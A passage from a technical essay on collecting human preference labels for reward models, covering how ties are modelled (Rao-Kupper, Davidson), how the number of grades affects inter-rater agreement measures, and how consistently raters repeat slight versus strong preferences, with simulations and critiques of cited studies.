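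A developer who discards those ties loses information. Suppose A gets 45 votes, B gets 35 and 20 are ties. A wins 56% of the votes if the ties are dropped, and 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model. The difference is small in one comparison, but *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that including ties systematically reduced the narrowest leads. Those leads take the most votes to confirm, so discarding ties makes an evaluation seem to need fewer votes than it does.

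A tie option also creates a new way to disagree, because one judge can call a tie where another picks a winner. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked experts to rank research reports in sets of three with gold, silver and bronze medals, allowing ties. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, and two experts judged each one. After the researchers converted the rankings to pairwise comparisons, the experts agreed on 55.0% of them, with a tie against a win counted as a disagreement.

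Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases receive half credit, but even if every disagreement involved one tie, half credit would raise it only to 77.5% (55% plus half of 45%). Giving full credit would explain the higher figure. In that case, the experts chose opposite sides in about 17% of pairs, and only one called a tie in another 28%. Either way, much of the disagreement was probably about whether a difference was large enough to mention, as it was when Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with direct choices.

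### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own, so a developer who collects ties can train on them directly. Rao and Kupper's version requires the felt difference to clear a threshold before a rater names a winner. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B, as before, and ν for a number that sets how readily raters call ties:

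P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν e^(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + ν e^d)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The formula is the threshold picture with three outcomes, where the threshold is the natural logarithm of ν. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If ν is 3, the threshold is about 1.1, and the rater calls a tie whenever she feels a difference between −1.1 and 1.1.

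Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement. He wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to depend only on the two scores, as they do in Bradley-Terry, whether or not raters can call a tie. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. This gives:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

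Here ν ≥ 0, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Zhao and colleagues fitted Davidson's model to their experts' answers. They write ν where Chen and colleagues write 2ν, so a value copied from one study to the other will be off by a factor of two.

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which makes ν equal to 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1 in Davidson's. The table uses those values and a score difference of 1 in favour of A. The last two columns show how often A wins if the developer discards the ties, and how often it wins if raters can't call a tie and flip a coin instead.

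| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A wins, ties discarded | A wins, ties decided by coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.1% | none | 26.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 81.3% | 68.3% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

Discarding ties is safe under Davidson's model but not under Rao and Kupper's. Under Davidson's, A wins 73.1% of the decisive answers, so a plain Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those answers would learn the correct difference of 1. Under Rao and Kupper's, A wins 81.3% of them, and the reward model would learn a difference of 1.47. It would be too confident in A because the threshold removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's.

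Forcing a choice has the opposite effect if raters guess. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the reward model would learn a difference of 0.77 instead of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that every score difference shrinks, but the order of two responses never reverses. With ν at 3, small differences shrink by about a quarter, and large ones by at most 0.51 points. Under Davidson's model with ν at 1, every difference shrinks by half.

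The damage depends heavily on how common ties are. Suppose equally good responses tied 21% of the time, as closely matched models do on Chatbot Arena. Small differences would then shrink by 4% under Rao and Kupper's model and by 21% under Davidson's. The Arena figure is only a rough guide, because two models can be evenly matched overall and still give responses of very different quality to most prompts. Fair guessing weakens the signal and wastes some of the raters' time, but the better response still wins more often than it loses.

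A developer could also use the table to test the argument for forcing a choice, by giving the same pairs to two groups of raters and offering only one group a tie. Suppose the answers from the group offered a tie match the Rao-Kupper row. The other group should then choose A 73.1% of the time if ties hide weak preferences that raters can report when they have to, or 68.3% of the time if ties reflect an inability to see any difference. A result above 73.1% would suggest that raters looked harder when they couldn't call a tie, as Nvidia hoped. The gap between the predictions is small, so the test would need many hundreds of answers. Nvidia's datasets can't settle the question because all of its raters used the forced form.

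### Training on tied pairs

A reward model can learn from ties if its loss function includes the probability of a tie. With Rao and Kupper's formula and ν = 3, a tied pair has a loss of 0.69 when the model scores the responses equally and 2.17 when it scores them three points apart. Training on a tied pair therefore pulls the two scores together, while training on a win pushes them apart.

Chen and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training. In one experiment, a model produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a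 tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, lowered translation quality. With the same tied pairs included, versions of DPO built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas produced models that translated about as well as a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and that stayed closer to their starting point. Experiments on French translation and on summarisation had similar results.

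This supports the common practice of leaving ties out of ordinary DPO. The case for the tie models is more modest, since they used twice as many pairs in the Chinese experiment to reach roughly the same quality. However, they were better at recognising ties. At one setting, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly identified 87.1% of new clear pairs but only 33.1% of new ties, while the Rao-Kupper version identified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties.

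However, no person labeled any of those pairs a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu also had to use language models to label ties, because few preference datasets include ties labeled by people. They found that training with the Rao-Kupper formula beat training with Bradley-Terry on those labels. Human ties could be less useful, because people can mean four different things by a tie and a language model may label ties more consistently than a group of people.

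*Reward Lightning* (2026) does use ties from human raters in a reward model for generated video. It reports that plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied videos sizeable score differences, and uses Rao and Kupper's formula to keep those differences near zero. Its tie parameter is 5, which implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. A developer who fixes this number in advance is making an assumption about the raters. The developer could instead estimate the parameter from the raters' answers, as Zhao and colleagues did for their painting experts.

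The simplest way to keep ties is to label each one as half a win for each side. On average, this has the same effect on a Bradley-Terry model as deciding each tie by a coin flip. *RENEW* (2026) compared half-win labels with leaving ties out, in a study of models that learn to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles. The differences were small and inconsistent, and most were within the margin of error. A program made the comparisons and declared a tie only when two predictions had identical errors, so its ties were much less noisy than a rater's.

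Random labels can even be useful, if the developer chooses the pairs carefully. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) takes a preferred response, changes a feature that shouldn't matter while keeping the substance about the same, and labels either version the winner with equal probability. Suppose the feature is wordiness and the model scores a padded version two points above the original. The loss is 0.13 if the label favours the padded version and 2.13 if it favours the original, for an average of 1.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 whatever the label, so training on such pairs teaches the model to stop rewarding padding.

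A pair whose responses the model already scores equally has no such effect. Moya and colleagues therefore select the pairs with the largest differences in model score, and they report that this reduces reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection does. They prove that this is the best way to choose using score differences alone, but only for a simplified model and a particular distribution of pairs. They also tested the method on language models.

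*PLC-DPO* (2026) treats randomly labelled ties as contamination. Its stress tests replace 5% to 30% of the pairs in a public preference dataset with pairs of equally scored responses in random order. This is compatible with the approach of Moya and colleagues, because they add ties to their existing comparisons rather than replacing any. The responses in their ties also differ only in features that shouldn't matter, whereas two responses that a rater finds equally good may differ in many ways that do.

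The benefit of forced choice depends on indifferent raters guessing at random. Their answers may then reduce the weight the reward model gives to length. If they instead tend to pick the longer response, the same pairs will train the model to prefer longer responses, or shorter ones under Nvidia's rule for near-ties.

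## The number of grades and agreement between raters

Two raters have more ways to disagree on a long scale than on a short one. If the only answers are A and B, they can disagree only about which response is better. With four strength grades on each side, both can prefer A and still give different answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Longer scales therefore tend to produce lower exact agreement even when the raters are just as reliable, although some other measures of agreement go up.

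### Five measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters gave the same ordered outcome. Side agreement is the share on which they preferred the same response, whatever the strength. If one rater answers "A slightly better" and the other "A much better", the pair counts toward side agreement but not exact agreement.

Neither measure allows for luck. Suppose two raters each choose A 70% of the time. Chance alone would make both choose A on 49% of pairs and both choose B on 9%, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

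κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two raters agree on 79% of pairs, kappa is 0.21 divided by 0.42, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so "A slightly better" against "A much better" counts as badly as "A much better" against "B much better". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with distance. With the usual quadratic weights, answers one step apart have a penalty of 1, answers two steps apart have a penalty of 4, and answers three steps apart have a penalty of 9. Then

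κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Whoever calculates agreement has to choose how to measure the distance between answers. On Nvidia's scale, −1 and 1 are neighbours because no answer lies between them, but their codes differ by 2. If the penalty is the square of the distance, a disagreement between them has a penalty of 1 when the program counts steps and 4 when it subtracts the codes.

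Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, but it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped some pairs. The ordinal version calculates the distance between two answers from the data. It counts the judgements that fall between them, adds half of the judgements at each, and squares the total. An answer that raters rarely choose therefore adds little to the distance between the answers on either side of it.

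### The same two raters on three scales

In this example, the true difference between two responses is 0.5 in favour of A. Each of two raters perceives that difference plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a single threshold at 0, each rater chooses A 69.1% of the time. Both choose A 47.8% of the time and both choose B 9.5%, so they agree about 57% of the time.

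Adding thresholds at −1 and 1 gives each side two strength grades. Each rater then answers "B much better" 7% of the time, "B slightly better" 24%, "A slightly better" 38% and "A much better" 31%. The chance that both give the same answer is the sum of the squares of these four probabilities, or about 30%. Seven thresholds, spaced 0.5 apart from −1.5 to 1.5, give eight outcomes and exact agreement of about 15%.

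The raters perceive the same differences with the same noise on all three scales, and they choose the same sides because every scale has a threshold at 0. Side agreement is therefore 57% on each scale, and a developer who binarised the answers would get identical data from all three.

If every pair in a dataset had a true difference of 0.5, kappa would be 0 on all three scales, because one rater's answer would not help predict the other's. The table therefore gives the agreement measures for a large dataset in which the true differences vary from pair to pair, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The raters are as noisy as before, so their felt differences have a correlation of 0.5. The outcomes are numbered in order.

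| Ordered outcomes | Exact agreement | Side agreement | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 39% | 67% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 22% | 67% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The two-outcome scale scores highest on exact agreement and Cohen's kappa, while the eight-outcome scale scores highest on weighted kappa and alpha. Side agreement doesn't distinguish between the scales. Weighted kappa rises because longer scales record more of what each rater felt. With even more outcomes, it would level off near 0.5, the correlation between the raters' feelings. Most of the gain comes from going from two outcomes to four.

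Researchers often label kappa values with words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. These labels do not account for the length of the scale. On a scale with eight outcomes, the same two raters have "slight" agreement by Cohen's kappa and "moderate" agreement by weighted kappa.

### Whether extra grades change the judgement

The example assumes that adding grades doesn't change the difference a rater feels between the two responses, which may not be true of real raters. A rater who has to decide between "slightly better" and "better" may reread both responses, notice an error and change her preference. She may also tire of making fine distinctions and read the next pair less carefully. Exact agreement can't reveal either effect, because it would fall with more grades anyway.

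An experiment could test for these effects by having groups of raters judge the same pairs of responses on scales of different lengths, then comparing how often the raters in each group choose the same side. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment like this on language model responses. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between true side agreement of 67% on one scale and 64% on another, a study would need about 4,000 pairs per scale if it used separate pairs for each. It should need fewer if it used the same pairs for both.

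Existing datasets are a poor substitute for an experiment that varies only the scale. Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia used different scales, but they also used different prompts, models and raters, any of which could affect agreement more than the scale does.

### Nvidia's three kappa values

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489, which they call moderate, for the raw answers in Nvidia's 2024 comparison data. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept the three closest answers on each pair and dropped pairs where those answers spanned more than two points. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped the pairs that averaged to 0.

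Most or all of this rise could come from the selection, because keeping the answers that agree would raise kappa even if the raters had no opinions. The indifferent raters who flipped coins in the earlier example would have a raw kappa of 0. With five such raters, the three closest answers always match, so kappa among those answers is 1. With three raters, kappa reaches 1 once the zeros are removed.

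Nvidia's raw kappa of 0.489 shows that its raters agreed more than they would have by chance. But the filtered figures are also less informative than they look because, once the zeros are removed, any pair with three usable answers has all three on the same side. If raters agreed on the side in this way but chose among the three strength grades at random, weighted kappa would still be 0.86 with penalties based on Nvidia's codes, or 0.77 with penalties based on counting steps. A final figure of 0.878 is therefore compatible with very little agreement about strength.

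Wang and colleagues compare the 0.878 with 0.791 for their raters' helpfulness marks on single responses, and conclude that the preference data are reliable. The 0.843 seems a fairer figure to compare with 0.791, since raters marking one response on a five-level scale can't split over which of two responses is better. Even then, the two tasks have different numbers of possible answers, which alone would affect weighted kappa.

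For a developer deciding whether to copy the scale, the raw 0.489 is the most useful of the three figures because it measures agreement before any filtering. The filtered figures measure agreement among the answers kept for training. To test whether filtering made the labels more accurate, Nvidia could hold back one rater's answer on each pair, filter the others, and check how often the held-back rater chose the same side as the answers that were kept. If raters chose sides at random, this would happen half the time, however high the kappa among the kept answers.

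### Merging grades before measuring agreement

Some researchers collect strength grades but merge them before they calculate agreement. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the Tülu chat models on the five-outcome scale described earlier, using the labels "clearly better", "slightly better" and "tie". The 18 raters were researchers or university students, and two of them judged each of 119 examples. To measure agreement, the team treated "clearly better" and "slightly better" as the same answer. It gave one point if the two raters agreed, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite sides. The average score was 0.72.

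Merging can't lower this score, because raters who gave the same answer before merging still do afterwards, and raters who disagreed only about strength now agree. So the score on the full scale would have been at most 0.72, but the evaluation doesn't include it. The half points also make the score lenient, because a rater who answered "tie" to everything would get at least 0.5 against any colleague.

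The same raters had an agreement of 0.84 on whether a single response was acceptable. This doesn't show that judging one response is more reliable than comparing two, because the acceptability question had two possible answers, the merged comparison had three, and neither agreement figure is corrected for chance.

Kappa can fall even when raw agreement rises. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three computer science graduate students to compare 100 pairs of worked solutions to maths problems. The students could answer that A was better, B was better, both were equally good or both were equally bad. The researchers then recalculated agreement with the two kinds of tie merged.

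| Annotators | Agreement, four labels | Agreement, ties merged | Kappa, four labels | Kappa, ties merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 77% | 78% | 0.695 | 0.659 |
| 1 and 3 | 83% | 83% | 0.772 | 0.727 |
| 2 and 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.667 | 0.615 |

Merging the ties removed only one disagreement, on a pair judged by annotators 1 and 2, but it raised the agreement expected by chance between them from about 25% of pairs with four labels to about 36% with three. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so almost the same answers produce a lower kappa.

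The audit's findings on ties can't show how much disagreement merging "slightly" and "clearly" would remove, because ties aren't strength grades. Annotators almost never confused "equally good" with "equally bad", probably because they could see the correct answer and the instructions linked each label to whether the solutions reached it. No similar criterion separates a slight preference from a clear one, so merging those two grades would presumably remove more disagreement.

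Researchers also sometimes use one measure of agreement for merged labels and another for the full scale. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether a single answer was complete or was missing minor, major or all information. They reported a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.328 when the labels were reduced to complete or incomplete, and a rank correlation of 0.325 on all four labels. Comparing these numbers doesn't show how merging affected agreement, because kappa and rank correlation are different kinds of quantity.

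The kappa here is also low partly because the answers were lopsided. Workers chose "complete" 67% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 56% agreement on the two-label version. A kappa of 0.328 then corresponds to raw agreement of about 70%.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar mixture when they tabulated agreement between people comparing research reports. Four studies, including their own, reported agreement of 55.0%, 68%, 68.4% and 84%, and a fifth reported a kappa of 0.87. Readers can't rank the raters in the first four studies, let alone compare them with the fifth, without knowing how many outcomes each study counted and how it treated ties.

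### The choice of pairs

Agreement also depends on how different the responses are, because small differences are harder to judge. If the true differences in the simulated dataset had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, equally careful raters would agree less. Kappa on the two-outcome scale would drop from 0.33 to 0.13 and side agreement from 67% to 56%.

In *PRE* (2024), a study of language models as evaluators, people first marked summaries on a five-level scale. They then compared each pair of summaries of the same text that had the same mark, using a scale from −3 to 3. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.458 for the marks and 0.298 for the comparisons. The lower alpha probably isn't evidence against graded comparisons, because pairs with the same mark were bound to include many close calls. An alpha of 0.298 on such pairs means that raters could still see some differences that the marks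 had missed.

The comparison scale in *PRE* was unusual because raters could enter any number between −3 and 3, including fractions. The named levels, from "strongly better" to "strongly worse" with a tie at 0, were only reference points. Exact agreement is nearly meaningless on such a scale because 1.2 and 1.3 count as different answers. Alpha can handle these ratings if it treats larger differences between them as larger disagreements.

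Both alphas are also higher than they would be for the raw answers, because the team discarded the highest and lowest label on each task. The totals imply about five labels per task, so roughly three remained. Like Nvidia's filter, this narrows the spread of answers regardless of how much the raters agreed.

### What psychology experiments found about scale length

In most experiments on the number of categories, people rate one thing at a time. In one of the best-known, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people to rate aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. They used scales with 2 to 11 categories and a 101-point scale in a different format. Scales with two, three or four categories did relatively badly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to tell items apart. Results improved up to about seven categories, but people's answers tended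 to be less consistent from one occasion to another on scales with more than ten.

The threshold model predicts the improvement up to seven grades even if longer scales don't make anyone judge better. In the simulated dataset, weighted kappa rises from 0.33 with two outcomes to 0.47 with eight, although each rater's underlying impressions are the same in both cases. Preston and Colman's short scales may have done badly only because they discarded information.

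The decline beyond ten grades is harder to explain this way. If people felt the same differences and applied the same thresholds each time, adding grades should keep helping slightly or stop making a difference. The decline suggests that very long scales make people's answers noisier, perhaps because people have no stable idea of what separates an 83 from an 84. However, the 101-point scale also looked different from the others, so its length may not be the only cause.

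In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students each marked the same 150 text items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in random order. The items came from six benchmarks and included chat responses, summaries and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is high when most of the variation in marks comes from differences between the items, and low when most of it comes from differences between raters or from noise. The ICC for the average of all twelve students was 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.941 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.953 on the 0 to 100 scale.

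Those figures are high mainly because averaging twelve people removes most of the noise. The standard formula for averages implies about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one student. Agreement was lowest on the middle scale, so it did not consistently rise or fall with scale length. That low result may depend on a few people. Among the six men, the panel's ICC fell from 0.904 on the shortest scale to 0.836 on the middle one, while for the six women it hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932).

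The students could give fractional marks on every scale, such as 3.5 on the scale from 0 to 5. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers and provides little evidence about how many separate grades a scale should have.

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared a seven-label scale with two continuous ones. Workers judged how positive each of 100 product reviews was by choosing one of seven labels, moving a slider or clicking on a blank line. Each review received ten judgements in each format. The ICC for one worker was 0.74 with the labels, 0.74 with the slider and 0.64 with the blank line. The slider had about a hundred positions but was no more reliable than the seven labels, so most of the finer distinctions it allowed were probably noise.

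The same study also tested a question split in two, in which workers graded any negative feelings in a review as slight, moderate or strong, and graded any positive feelings separately. Splitting the question lowered the ICC from 0.74 to 0.60 with labels, and lowered it to 0.65 with the slider. It made almost no difference on the blank line. These results suggest that one-step and two-step designs may not be equivalent, but the analogy with comparing responses is loose. A worker could find both positive and negative feelings in one review, whereas a rater in a two-step comparison picks one response and then grades only that choice.

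Individual raters are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowdworkers rated words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and some of them rated the same term more than once. Their answers differed 37% of the time, and more often when more time had passed between ratings. The average change was 1.27 points when they differed, so at least 73% of the changes were by a single point. Exact agreement counts a one-point change as full disagreement, while weighted kappa barely penalises it.

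All four studies concern single items, and their results may not carry over to comparisons. Someone rating a restaurant from 1 to 7 has to remember what a 5 means, and that memory may drift. A rater comparing two responses can look at both, and the middle of the scale naturally means they are equal, which might let her use more categories consistently. But she has to read twice as much text before she answers, and a fine distinction between two long responses may be harder to keep in mind than an impression of one meal.

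*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared ratings with pairwise choices directly, using animated gestures. Agreement was low for both, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for pairwise choices. Weighted kappa tends to be higher on longer scales when the raters are equally reliable, so if the rating scale had more possible answers than the pairwise choice, these figures probably understate the advantage of pairwise choices.

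### Graded comparisons before language models

Graded comparisons date back to at least 1952, when the statistician Henry Scheffé published a method for analysing paired comparisons in which judges say how strongly they prefer one item. They might use a seven-point scale from a strong preference for the first item to a strong preference for the second, with "no preference" as the midpoint. His method treats the grades as numbers and averages them, which assumes that the step from a slight to a moderate preference is as large as the step from moderate to strong. The threshold model doesn't require this assumption.

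The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a similar scale for testing telephone speech. Listeners hear two samples and rate the second against the first, from −3 for "much worse" to 3 for "much better", with 0 for "about the same". The three positive grades are "slightly better", "better" and "much better", the same words that Nvidia uses. If Nvidia's raters could answer 0, the two scales would have the same seven outcomes.

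The long use of seven-point comparisons shows that people can manage three strength grades on each side and a tie, but it doesn't establish that three is the best number. Scheffé contributed a way to analyse graded answers, and the ITU's scale is a standard that makes tests comparable. Learning whether two or four grades would work better would still require a test that varies only the number of grades.

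### Time and effort

A developer with a fixed budget has to weigh extra grades against extra raters. In the simulated dataset, one rater on a four-outcome scale is about as reliable as the average of 1.6 raters on a two-outcome scale, and one rater on an eight-outcome scale is about as reliable as the average of 1.8. Going from two outcomes to four therefore improves reliability much more than going from four to eight. Two raters on the two-outcome scale would be slightly more reliable than one rater on either of the larger scales. These figures assume that all raters use the same thresholds. If raters differ in how readily they say "much better", the extra grades improve reliability less.

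The relative cost of adding grades depends on how long raters spend reading. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31 an hour, and ranking a set of three research reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each expert's ranking cost about $25. The judgements for *PRE* cost about ten cents each. Nobody seems to have published timings for the same comparisons with different numbers of grades, but choosing a grade should take little time compared with reading three reports. Adding a second expert would take much longer, because that expert would have to read all three reports too.

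Methods that avoid grades by collecting more judgements can be slow. In best-worst scaling, people see several items, usually four, and choose the best and the worst. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of work when there are many items. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), each worker needed 45 comparisons to cover ten images, compared with ten star ratings. Twenty images would require 190 comparisons.

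Reward model training doesn't require every possible pair, and many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the growth in the number of possible pairs is less of a problem there. It matters more when raters rank several responses to the same prompt. Graded answers might then reduce the number of comparisons needed, since "A is much better than B" and "B is slightly better than C" also indicate how A compares with C.

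Raters may not care much whether they make pairwise choices or give ratings. In the gesture study, an estimated 56% preferred pairwise choices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 46% to 66%, so the result doesn't establish a preference either way. Reading long responses is likely to tire raters more than the number of grades does. For short responses, choosing a grade may take a noticeable share of the time, and a second rater's judgment of which response is better could be more useful than a finer grade from the first.

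## Slight and strong preferences, and how differently raters use them

If "much better" and "slightly better" reflect different strengths of preference, a rater who judges the same pair twice should repeat a strong preference more often than a slight one. Few studies of language model feedback have raters judge the same pair twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of chat models' memory mentioned earlier, did so on a small scale.

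### Judging the same pair twice

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers counted how often each person preferred the same response both times, regardless of how strong the preference was.

| First answer | Same response preferred on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
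| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both grades | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, but the sample is too small to establish that this would happen in general. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 37. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the 75 judgements as independent when they came from only ten people. If four of the twelve slight preferences that changed had stayed the same, the two rates would have been almost equal. A study would need about 150 repeats of each grade to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points.

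The scale also had a tie option, and a tie on the second occasion counted as a change. This probably affected slight preferences more, because "slightly better" is next to "about the same" and "much better" is two steps away. The counts don't separate participants who switched sides from those who moved to a tie. This matters to developers because a switch suggests that the original label may be wrong, while a tie suggests only that the preference was weak.

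The threshold picture also predicts a gap, because a strong answer usually comes from a large true difference, which noise is unlikely to reverse. On the four-outcome scale in the previous section, the simulated raters would choose the same side again 76% of the time after a strong preference and 58% after a slight one. These figures are close to the study's, but that is partly luck, since the simulation has no tie option and its settings weren't chosen to match these participants.

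For each participant, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and picked the 15 whose responses differed most in ways related to that person's memories. People might be less consistent on ordinary pairs, where the responses are often more alike.

The researchers decided that slight preferences were too inconsistent and used only the "much better" subset for their reward model. This left 291 pairs from the 673 judgements that had named a side, a reduction based largely on 29 repeats. Slight preferences may still have been informative, because a participant who answered at random on the repeat, calling ties as often as people did in the full dataset, would have matched her first choice only 41% of the time, compared with the observed 58.6%. With so few repeats, however, even that difference is uncertain.

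### Llama 2's accuracy on each grade

Meta's results for Llama 2 provide indirect evidence from a much larger dataset. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater had chosen. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on both kinds of comparison.

| Test comparisons | Reward model | "Significantly better" | "Better" | "Slightly better" | "Negligibly better/ unsure" |
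|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |

Accuracy falls with every step down the scale in all four rows. One likely reason is that raters chose less consistently when they felt less strongly, which would make their choices harder to predict. But accuracy also depends on the model. The first two rows use the same comparisons and human answers, so rater consistency can't explain why the safety model, in the second row, is 16 points less accurate on "significantly better" pairs.

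A model can also fail on pairs that people find easy. If one of two maths solutions contains a wrong step, competent raters may all choose the other, while the reward model misses the error. Conversely, a model can predict slight preferences well by learning a superficial habit that raters share, such as choosing the longer of two equally good responses, even though those preferences are weak evidence of quality. Meta's training method may also have contributed to the pattern, because it pushed the scores within strongly graded pairs further apart.

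Model accuracy sets a lower limit on how consistent the raters are. Suppose two raters from the same pool judge each pair independently. If a model predicts one rater's choice with accuracy a, the two raters must choose the same side at least a² + (1 − a)² of the time, because no model can predict choices better than the raters' own leanings allow. An accuracy of 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs implies that raters agree on the better response at least 69% of the time. On the weakest grade, an accuracy of 54.7% implies agreement of at least 50.4%, so the raters could be mostly guessing, or they could be agreeing for reasons the model didn't learn.

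A model can predict a rater's preferences more accurately than the rater repeats them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences. But suppose a rater prefers A 85% of the time. She'll give the same answer twice about 75% of the time, while a model that always predicts A will be right 85% of the time. The reward model may therefore have had more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

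Meta's remark that raters agreed more often on distinct pairs is more direct evidence than the accuracies, but it comes without figures.

### Two vendors with different patterns of grades

Raters can each be consistent and still mean different things by "better". Nvidia's 2025 dataset, which used raters from two vendors, may be an example. Preferences from Scale AI's raters peaked near "better" on both sides, while those from Translated's raters, who compared the multilingual pairs, peaked near 0. The standard deviation was 1.70 for the multilingual pairs, compared with 1.92 for code, 2.04 for general questions and 2.06 for science.

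Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023. Models were weaker then, especially in languages other than English, and users may have kept their requests simple.

Some details favour each explanation. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet preferences on code had two peaks, like those in the other groups that Scale AI handled, which suggests that the source of the prompts wasn't decisive. On the other hand, Nvidia's 2024 dataset used English prompts from ShareGPT, and its preferences peaked near 0 too. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the prompts' source, because requests for code may be harder than other ShareGPT prompts, and the 2024 dataset was collected separately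 with its own responses.

The raters' countries don't seem to explain the difference. About 57% of the raters for general questions were in the United States. Of the raters for code, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, but the pattern of grades was similar.

Nvidia's method of combining raters' answers could have exaggerated any difference between the vendors. When three raters split two to one, Nvidia records a 0 if they all used "slightly better" but removes the pair if they all used "better". A vendor that encourages stronger grades will therefore produce fewer zeros, partly because Nvidia removes its disagreements from the dataset.

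The published data can't separate the two explanations, because Translated's raters judged all the multilingual pairs and Scale AI's raters judged all the others. Nvidia could settle much of the question by giving both groups the same few hundred English pairs. If Scale AI's raters still used stronger grades, the prompts couldn't explain the difference.

If Scale AI's raters had lower thresholds, a "better" from them would indicate a smaller difference than a "better" from Translated's raters. Training on the combined data with any method that gives stronger grades more weight would then give the English pairs too much influence.

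### The same feelings with different thresholds

In this example, two raters, Ruth and Omar, compare six pairs of responses, and for each pair they both perceive the same difference. Ruth says "better" once the difference reaches 0.5 and "much better" once it reaches 1.5. Omar's thresholds are 1.5 and 3.

| Pair | Felt difference (positive favours A) | Ruth's answer | Omar's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
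| 1 | 0.3 | A slightly better | A slightly better |
| 2 | 0.8 | A better | A slightly better |
| 3 | −1.2 | B better | B slightly better |
| 4 | 1.7 | A much better | A better |
| 5 | −2.4 | B much better | B better |
| 6 | 3.2 | A much better | A much better |

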